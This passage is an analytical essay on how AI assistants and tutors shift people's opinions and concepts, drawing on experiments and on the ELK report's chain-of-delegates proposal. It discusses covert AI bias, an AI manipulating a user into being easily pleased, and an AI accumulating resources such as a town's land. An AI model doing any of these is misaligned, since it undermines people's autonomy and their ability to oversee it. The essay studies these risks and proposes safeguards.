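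An AI writing assistant can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. People who saw the suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the favoured side as people who wrote alone.

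In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The favourable assistant moved survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small, but few people were wary of the assistant. Even when it contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

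New arguments probably don't explain the whole effect. Persuasion by argument should build gradually, but the posts leaned toward the assistant's position from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without firm attitudes may partly infer their opinions from what they write.

A 2026 follow-up tested this on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of its suggestions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes the two experiments, which involved 2,582 people, and reports that the same suggestions had less influence when shown as plain text. Warning people about the bias,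 before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

AI can influence people when they read as well as when they write. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary moved towards its position, and moved further when it was at the top of the page instead of the middle.

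All of these experiments measured opinions soon after the influence. Someone who changes their mind about the death penalty still means the same thing by "death penalty". But Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because they wanted a subject not dominated by entrenched views, and people new to a domain have few such views about it. A newcomer may therefore accept a tutor's remark that Bob remembers the capital of France with little resistance.

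Glickman and Sharot found that people can also learn an AI's biases and apply them to new cases. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but the participants called 53% of them sad. A neural network trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad. Another group then gave their own answer to each set before seeing the network's. This group had called 49.9% of sets sad before working with the network. The share rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and to 61.4% in the last round.

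The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every set as more sad. This is worrying for unsettled questions, because people's answers to them are bound to be inconsistent. If 53% of doctors say that patients like Bob remember and 47% say they don't, an AI trained on their answers might teach every student that such patients remember, and the students wouldn't learn that doctors were almost evenly divided.

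### Cases that the rule leaves open

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether help from AI changes the boundary of a concept people are learning. To test this, researchers would have to teach the same new domain to several groups, varying only the words, the examples or their order. Weeks later, they would ask everyone to judge some borderline cases, with all the facts provided, and compare the answers. Two existing experiments come close, but each lacks something the other has.

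In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. A typical rule was that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants saw advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct except for samples with 40% dark cells, which were always labelled positive. Everyone then sorted 25 samples unaided. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule did not classify them.

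People who had worked with the AI put an average of 2.91 of these five samples in the category it would have favoured, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone. In a second experiment, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 199 participants, and 0.61 in the second, which had 197.

The AI seems to have extended people's concept of "positive" to cases that nobody had ruled on, but people may instead have thought that most of the cells were dark, since each sample had 2,500, far too many to count. Telling them that half the cells were dark and asking again would have shown whether their concept had changed or only their impression of the sample. The experiment measured only their judgements, within minutes of the advice.

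It also casts doubt on whether noticing the AI's mistakes or working alone first protects people from its influence. In the second study, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet its influence persisted. Participants who worked alone first misjudged 7% of the samples with 40% dark cells, but they misjudged 37% once the AI began to advise them.

Schroeder and colleagues used concepts with more natural gaps. They had 410 people label passages from conversations, most of them about the pandemic and vaccination in New York. The labels included one for people who based their decisions on data and one for health education and support by community organisations. Without help, a majority of the five people who read each passage chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw its suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented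 them. Majorities applied the label about data to 4 of 200 passages without suggestions and to 19 with them.

The participants kept paying attention when they had suggestions. They worked no faster, and they did no worse on check questions that used labels on which nearly everyone agrees. We would expect this pattern if people's labels had changed for disputed cases but not for clear ones. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the concept people were labelling became more like the model's. However, the suggestions were on the screen the whole time, so people may have deferred to them without changing what they thought the label meant. Vicente and Matute tested people after the AI was removed, but may have measured only what people saw.

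### Many learners with one teacher

People who follow the same model also agree more with each other. In the labelling experiment, the five readers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. An examiner who treated agreement as a sign that the concept was settled would have passed the group that saw the highlights more readily.

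Researchers have also found that groups write less varied text when they use AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite work by Padmakumar and He, by Anderson and colleagues, and by others as evidence of this. Jakesch and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter and more predictable texts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives estimates that language models had already processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and had modified 22% of the content of computer science papers by that September. But variety in writing is only a rough guide to variety in concepts, because people can describe different ideas in the same phrases.

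Qiu and colleagues use a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations to study a loop in which AI systems learn from people's opinions and then teach people what they have learned. The researchers suspect that this loop could lead to lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to change.

The mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity. In each round, everyone takes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines people's current estimates and announces the result, and people combine this with their own measurements. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier estimates. So they count the same evidence twice, become too confident, and pass this confidence back to the AI.

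Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Lock-in happens if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old opinions changes on each pass through the loop. With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the factor is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so old opinions fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, so old opinions quadruple in weight on each pass, and new measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate, cannot outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this case the group never settles on the true value. They note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large number of users does not necessarily cause lock-in.

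In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model simulated people with opinions on a contested topic from an online forum. In each round, they consulted an authority they believed to be an expert, but its only information was what they had told it. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had clustered near one extreme or the other. The simulated people received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the result illustrates how lock-in could happen but doesn't show how likely it is among real people.

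The evidence from real conversations is less consistent. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of chats between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. It also tended to turn downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. The study also covers only what people bring up with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe or what they mean by their words.

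The mathematical model assumes a true value that the group can miss. An unsettled question has no such value, but the feedback loop might settle it. If every hospital's tutor learned from doctors whom an earlier version had taught, a slight preference for one use of "remember" could become universal. Jackman might not accept that this change revealed what the word had always meant, because it would have spread through a chatbot's habits and not for epistemic reasons. The doctors would see that they all agreed, but they would not see how the agreement had come about.

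### Human teachers do this too

A human teacher also chooses the words, the examples and their order. Naturalists named Grant's zebra without AI guidance, and the Harvard committee gave doctors around the world a new criterion for death. Criteria drift is also familiar in schools. *Who Validates the Validators?* points out that teachers often revise their marking schemes as they read more of their students' work.

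In direct comparisons, AI does not always influence people more than other people do. Yakura and colleagues say that the effect in their picture game was about as large as those in studies of conversations between people. Glickman and Sharot found that participants became more biased after seeing the network's answers to the faces, but not after seeing other people's. However, the people's answers were much less biased, so there was less bias to learn. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants still became more biased, though less so. A human teacher with equally consistent habits would probably influence pupils too.

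The label "AI" itself affected whether participants changed their answers. They did so in 11% of cases when their answer differed from another person's and in 33% when it differed from the network's. When the researchers presented other people's answers as an AI's, participants changed theirs in 32% of cases. So part of the influence came from what people believed about AI, which could change as they get used to it.

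The same influence can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they always answered before seeing its estimate. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that character descriptions written by ChatGPT could make people's choices of traits for men and women more or less stereotyped, depending on the descriptions.

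Refusing AI help would mean giving up some gains in learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI, describes a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active lesson in class. In another study, ordinary generative AI raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later.

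AI could also widen the range of concepts people consider. One of the practitioners said the suggested criteria helped with writer's block, and an AI tutor could just as easily suggest rival definitions of remembering and the best case for each. The tutor could also teach one group of doctors the mild cases first and another the severe cases first, which would be expensive with human teachers. Whether AI narrows or widens people's thinking depends partly on what its developers ask it to do.

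AI teaching may differ from human teaching most in scale. A single model can teach millions of people with the same habits, whereas human teachers' habits vary, and pupils of different teachers can compare what they learned. Yakura and colleagues liken this to early broadcasting, in which a few sources reached everyone. National curricula and standard textbooks also reach whole generations, but critics can read a textbook and argue about it in public. A chatbot teaches through private conversations, and nobody can read them all.

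### What would make an influence objectionable

If all teaching shapes concepts, AI help can't be wrong just because it shapes them too. Secrecy seems a more likely problem, but it is hard to say what harm it did in the picture game, where 97% of people noticed nothing unusual about the chatbot's choice of words. Children absorb their parents' vocabulary in much the same way.

Influence can be harmful without a bad motive, although a bad motive makes it worse. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may be opinionated by accident. If a tutor teaches doctors a concept of memory that leaves out whether patients can recognise their own past, those patients are no better off when the omission is unintentional.

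It seems more useful to ask whether people would still accept a concept after learning how they came to have it. The players who said "mug" presumably wouldn't mind. A doctor who learns that the tutor began with mild cases only because they came first in its database might want to reconsider the severe ones. If the doctor then reaches the same view, the accidental order of the cases has done no harm.

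People have to judge an influence on their concepts using the concepts they now have. A doctor whose idea of remembering came from an AI tutor may use that idea to judge whether the tutor's lessons were fair. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, which suggests that knowing about an influence doesn't cancel it. The worst case is subtle manipulation, where people wouldn't recognise the influence on their later conclusions before or after it happened, so we would learn nothing by asking whether they mind. Someone who learned the domain another way might still notice, so an influence is more dangerous when it reaches everyone at once.

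The teacher's stake in the result also matters. People would object if a company that makes memory machines wrote the official definition of memory, even if the definition was reasonable and every statement supporting it was true. In staged learning, the concepts people adopt partly determine what the AI may do next. Developers might reward a tutor whenever its learners pass the readiness test, just to make it teach well. This would also reward lessons that make "remember" easy to apply and leave out the awkward patients, even if no one had trained the tutor to want to open the domain.

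This conflict of interest would be smaller if the model that will adjust the machines didn't also write the lessons. People could write them themselves or use a different model. Using a different model is cheaper, but two models that learned from much the same text may share habits. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama, a model from another company, agreed with each other about the labels more closely than either agreed with people working on their own.

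## Handing judgements to wiser future people

Each round of staged learning teaches people the concepts they need to judge one domain. The doctors who learn about memory machines will then use their new concepts to judge the next domain, so a slant they picked up from an AI tutor could affect every later round. After enough rounds, the people who decide what AI may do will be using concepts that nobody alive today could understand. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar process near the end of the ELK report, but as a chain of people rather than a series of domains.

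The chain is needed because people can't use narrow elicitation to judge the distant future. If a plan leads to events people have no concepts for, even an honest reporter can't usefully tell them how good the plan is. But people can still say whom they would trust to judge it.

### A chain of delegates

Suppose Alice's AI is deciding whether to lock her door tonight. Christiano and colleagues offer this procedure as a rough proposal:

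1. The AI considers many possible futures. Alice asks the reporter about the versions of herself who would exist in them 24 hours from now, and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. If one of them has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
2. This delegate picks another from the same range of futures. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts her choice.
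3. The AI repeats the second step many times, each time with the newest delegate.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Alice judges only what happens to her delegate during one day, and does not try to calculate the long-run effects of trusting that delegate. She will usually choose a version of herself, because she trusts people similar to her. But she might choose someone else if she were about to die or knew somebody wiser, and she can also choose a machine. Two AI systems could debate the choice in front of her, and the reporter could settle questions of fact.

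In a later discussion, a co-author of the report explained why the steps are short. Someone today might not be able to tell whether a person in 2030 was living well. Someone in 2029 could tell, and someone in 2028 could judge whether the person in 2029 deserved trust. If Alice tried to judge a delegate fifty years away, the delegate's life might look so strange that Alice could only ask whether the delegate seemed happy, which would be a weak test because people who have been manipulated can seem very happy.

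Alice can't say today whether a patient who relies on a memory machine remembers anything, but she can say whether she would trust a version of herself who had spent the day reading doctors' case notes and arguing about them with friends. If each version hands the judgement to the next in this way, the delegate after a thousand such days might have a settled concept of remembering with a machine, and could judge plans that Alice could not. The chain includes no test of whether a delegate is ready, so its safety depends on each person's trust in the next.

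### What the AI does in the meantime

Christiano and colleagues think the AI needs to know only that future people will want to be alive, unharmed and able to get what they eventually decide they want, so it doesn't have to predict the opinions of distant delegates in any detail. In the meantime, the AI keeps people safe and gathers "flexible influence" on their behalf, meaning resources such as money that are useful for almost any purpose.

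An AI with bad goals would also want resources its future copies could use, and would have to reason about a long series of those copies. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope a safe AI of equal ability can plan for a long series of delegates. They don't mind if no AI can plan that far ahead, because then no rival can take control of the distant future either.

The proposal also assumes that people are fairly easy to protect and are content for AI to wait. Christiano and colleagues add that the AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and will say, and that the people in the chain must be basically reasonable. The last assumption is doubtful if an AI has taught everyone in the chain.

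Gathering influence is also hard to reconcile with the hold in staged learning. Suppose the AI buys most of a town's land and businesses to keep options open for the town's grandchildren. Everyone is safe, and the AI will hand over the property when the grandchildren ask. But the purchases may have made it ambiguous whether the town's people still run their own affairs, before anyone has learned how to judge that. A strict hold would forbid such purchases, and the AI might then fall behind competitors that observed no such limit.

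Later delegates may also discover that the AI made a mistake years earlier, perhaps by failing to save enough to feed them. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to predict such complaints and act on them before it makes the mistake. But acting on a complaint would prevent the future in which the delegate makes it. In the later discussion, one author conceded that people might keep quiet about a past mistake because reporting it would mean they never existed, and said it was unclear how to handle this.

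### Two related proposals

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense he wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning to questions Fred doesn't yet know how to ask, by modelling how people would develop together. Where it couldn't predict the result, it would leave options open. It would need much stronger agreement to promote something than to prevent something. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. *Societal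 and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that the proposal assumes a coherent set of values already exists to be discovered, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that the AI would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation, and prefers to start from requirements that people can check today, such as accuracy and honesty.

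The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes time to work out for itself what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. It also reports the objection that making humanity safe would itself require irreversible decisions, for instance about global government, which people were supposed to reflect on first. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes Hanson's 2021 objection that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the idea seems to treat a lack of time to think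 as humanity's main problem. MacAskill has since broadened the proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the long reflection is one possible version of "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a very good future without having decided what that future is.

The chain of delegates is less demanding than either proposal. People carry on with their lives instead of stopping to reflect for centuries, and the AI needs only rough predictions about what they will eventually want. But the chain doesn't guarantee that different people will eventually agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

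People now agree about the value of health partly because health helps with almost any aim. Forethought expects this kind of agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue much more specific aims. Superintelligent advisers might not restore it, because people could choose advisers with different training and personalities. Alice's first hundred delegates would probably get on well with Bob's first hundred, but their ten-thousandth delegates might not even agree on what counts as a person. A town that shares one AI would need a way to decide whose delegates to follow.

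### Errors along the chain

Even one person's chain can go wrong through small errors. Suppose each handover has an independent 0.99 probability of preserving what matters, and nobody can recover it once it is lost. The chance that it survives 100 handovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Cutting the risk of loss at each handover from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that chance to about 0.90.

With one handover a day, 100 handovers take little more than three months, and a century contains about 36,500. If the chance of surviving each handover is 0.999, the chance of surviving a century of them is practically zero. A 90% chance of surviving the century would require a probability of loss of about 1 in 350,000 at each handover.

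Choosing favourites adds to the risk. If the AI offers Alice a million possible delegates, the one she likes best may be the one she most overrates. Christiano and colleagues note that a person Alice picks may be unusually likely to choose badly, in which case it may be better to delegate to a range of people.

Christiano and colleagues' main reply to the danger of accumulating error is that people would run the same risk without AI. People already make choices every day that affect who they become, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". With AI, they can still be as cautious about their own growth as they were before. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that this leads to a good outcome. Their priority is to keep cautious people from falling so far behind less cautious ones that they no longer matter.

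The reply is right that AI doesn't create the problem, but AI could still increase the risk. People who learn faster with AI may change as much in a year as they once did in ten, which gives them less time to notice that something is missing. People's mistakes also used to differ from town to town, so a traveller could point them out. If everyone has the same tutor, a whole generation may lose the same thing at the same handover.

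The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people do recover things they have lost. If each handover still has a 1% chance of losing what matters, but each handover after a loss has a 10% chance of restoring it, then in the long run people will have it about 91% of the time (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91). With no chance of recovery, it would have a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers.

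A chain can therefore tolerate quite frequent errors if later people can correct them, but they can do that only if somebody still knows what was lost. If every doctor stops asking whether patients can recognise their own past, the question may survive only in old notes, or among people who learned about memory some other way.

### The paperclip advertisement

An attacker could also cause an error on purpose. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. The viewer sees nothing wrong with the advertisement beforehand or with their own reasoning afterwards. An AI that only asked the later person would conclude that things had gone very well.

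A narrow reporter can't reliably detect this manipulation, because it may mistake a clever plan that nobody understands for chance. Christiano and colleagues rely instead on manipulation being rare. For example, only a very carefully selected advertisement would make a viewer love paperclips, and nearly all other advertisements would leave the viewer with ordinary opinions. They propose comparing many futures that look equally good to the present person and distrusting any conclusion that people reach in only a few.

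Suppose Alice could watch any of 1,000 advertisements tonight. She doesn't know how any of them would affect her, so she has no preference among the 1,000 delegates who would result. Only the marketer's advertisement would make her love paperclips. The AI predicts how each delegate would rate two plans in five years' time, on a scale from 0 to 100. With invented ratings, the results might be:

| Delegates | Fill the town with paperclips | Build a hospital |
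|---|---|---|
| The one who saw the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 0 |
| Each of the other 999 | 5 | 60 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 5.1 | 59.9 |

The marketer makes sure that Alice sees the advertisement. An AI that asked only the resulting delegate would choose the paperclips, but one that used the average would choose the hospital. The second AI would also have a reason to keep Alice away from the advertisement, since the average delegate wouldn't want her to spend her life on paperclips. Nobody has to discover how the advertisement works, or even that it was manipulative.

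The AI must be able to predict the effects of the advertisements about as well as the marketer can. If it can't, Christiano and colleagues hope that it can at least reason in general terms about what somebody like the marketer might attempt. The AI also has to consider what the marketer could have done but didn't. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether people can ask an AI such questions, even after solving ELK. They call the approach their current best guess and expect that finding out whether it is viable will take much more work.

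The AI itself might manipulate Alice. Earning money for her in a competitive economy is hard, and turning her into someone who is delighted with very little might be easier. To remove this incentive, Christiano and colleagues would have a delegate from one future judge another, instead of letting people rate the future they live in. The reporter would answer the delegate's questions about the future being judged, and making its inhabitants easy to please would not raise its score. They list among the serious complications that the judge may have different tastes from the people who live there.

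The averaging test can also suppress a good idea. Suppose one of the 1,000 futures contains a conversation that persuades Alice, for sound reasons, that she has been treating animals cruelly. Her new opinion has the same weight in the average as the love of paperclips. The AI could repeat the conversation to the other 999 delegates and see whether they agree, but a skilled manipulator's argument might persuade them too.

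### Only one atmosphere keeps people sane

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the average is wrong. Suppose people need a particular mixture of gases at a particular pressure. In a slightly different atmosphere they feel fine, but over many years their thinking goes astray, too slowly for an outside observer to notice. If the AI compares 1,000 atmospheres and only the ordinary one keeps people sane, 999 delegates will have gone mad. Under the test, their shared conclusions would count as sound and the sane delegate's as the product of manipulation.

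To avoid this, they would let other evidence overrule the average. The AI could give more weight to the future whose conditions are most like those humans have always lived in, even if it didn't know why a different atmosphere causes madness. They warn against simply favouring whatever would happen if nobody intervened, because that may include manipulation by clever adversaries.

This exception works well for air because people have always breathed the same mixture. It gives less guidance about how to learn a new domain. No one has ever learned what a memory machine does, so there are no traditional conditions to restore. The closest match may be the way people have learned other difficult subjects, from several teachers who disagreed and with enough time for pupils to compare notes.

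Averaging also can't reveal a slant that is present in every future, because the test detects only influences that differ between futures. Christiano and colleagues don't discuss this limitation. Suppose the AI compares 1,000 courses on memory machines, with the cases in a different order each time. If the doctors' final use of "remember" depends on the order, their answers will differ and the test will reveal it. But if the same tutor teaches every course and never mentions patients who can't recognise their own past, all 1,000 groups may agree on a definition that leaves those patients out, and the average will look like excellent evidence for that definition.

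Adding futures in which doctors learn without the tutor would reveal the slant. But the test compares only futures that look equally good in advance, and futures without the tutor would look worse because doctors would learn more slowly and patients would wait longer for treatment. The test would therefore tend to exclude the comparison people most need. They could deliberately include a few of these slower futures, but they would still depend on the AI to predict accurately what they would have learned without it.

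### Comparisons that people can make themselves

People can avoid this dependence by arranging some of the comparisons in the real world, so that the AI doesn't have to predict the opinions of people who will never exist. They could use several independent teachers, keep some groups of learners away from AI, or wait before adopting new definitions.

**Several independent teachers.** Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for reporters. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters, using different methods and data from people who might make different mistakes. They would treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter's answer indicated tampering. A reporter that fails will probably give the answer a human would believe, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention. This reasoning fails if anyone trains the reporters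 to give alarming answers or to disagree for the sake of it.

A lone dissenter among teachers has a slightly different use. Suppose four tutors say that Bob remembers the capital of France and a fifth says that he doesn't. Even if the fifth hasn't noticed any fact that the others missed, the doctors learn from the disagreement that there is something to decide. They might never have learned this from a single tutor.

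The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. People who meet the same cases in different orders can end up using a word differently, so varying the lessons should reveal some choices that would go unnoticed in a single course. AI tutors from different companies may not be independent, since the models that Schroeder and colleagues compared seemed to share habits. Human teachers who had never used those models would probably provide a better contrast.

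Experiments give more support to the idea that groups that learn without AI can expose its influence. Schroeder and colleagues, and Vicente and Matute in their study of an invented disease, compared people who had AI advice with people who worked without it, and found that the AI had shifted people's judgements. These experiments were short, and neither showed that a concept had changed permanently. But they do show that a comparison group can reveal a shift that the people affected would struggle to see in themselves.

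Examiners would need fairly large groups to detect a small slant. Suppose 50% of the doctors who learn without AI say that patients like Bob remember, compared with 60% of those who learn with it. Examiners would need nearly 400 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. If the figures were 50% and 80%, about 40 in each group would be enough. In a specialism with only a few dozen experts, examiners could detect a large slant but would probably miss a small one.

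Learning without AI can also put learners at a disadvantage, as it did the Go players who fell behind during their army service. If doctors need three years to learn a domain without AI and little more than one year with it, patients will either wait almost two more years or receive treatment before the comparison is complete. One compromise would be to offer only the reversible treatments until the group learning without AI finishes.

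It may be hard to keep the groups separate. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in unscripted podcasts, so people who never use a chatbot can still hear its vocabulary from those who do. The doctors who learn without AI would need their own textbooks and seminars, and perhaps their own patients. They could still be valuable after the comparison, because they might remember a question that everyone else had stopped asking. In the earlier calculation, such people provide the 10% chance of recovery.

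Before adopting a new definition, doctors could use it alongside the old one for several years and record the result under each. During that time, the AI could be limited to acting on cases where both gave the same result. A definition that was merely fashionable might fall out of use before the AI came to depend on it.

Some fashions fade quickly, as "delve" did in podcasts, but other words associated with ChatGPT stayed popular, so waiting doesn't remove every influence. Most of the experiments on AI's influence tested people within minutes, which is too soon to show whether an altered judgement would last for years.

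The history of brain death also gives mixed support. Doctors and lawyers had thirteen years to debate the Harvard committee's criterion before the model law appeared, yet the law's wording still caused disputes decades later. We can't tell from a single case whether a faster decision would have been worse.

MacAskill has proposed something similar for much larger decisions. In *Why viatopia is important*, he suggests that a global constitutional convention could repeatedly extend its work as people discover more questions to consider. This is useful because nobody has to know in advance how long the thinking will take, but the proposal isn't evidence that delay improves decisions.

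A waiting period can become a formality if people build on the new definition before it ends. Hospitals might buy machines designed around it and medical schools might teach nothing else, and as Hanson would expect, going back would then be too expensive. People could limit this by capping the number of patients treated under the new definition during the trial. They could also give the final decision to a panel that included some of the doctors who had learned without AI, since doctors who had used the definition every day for five years might no longer notice anything odd about it.
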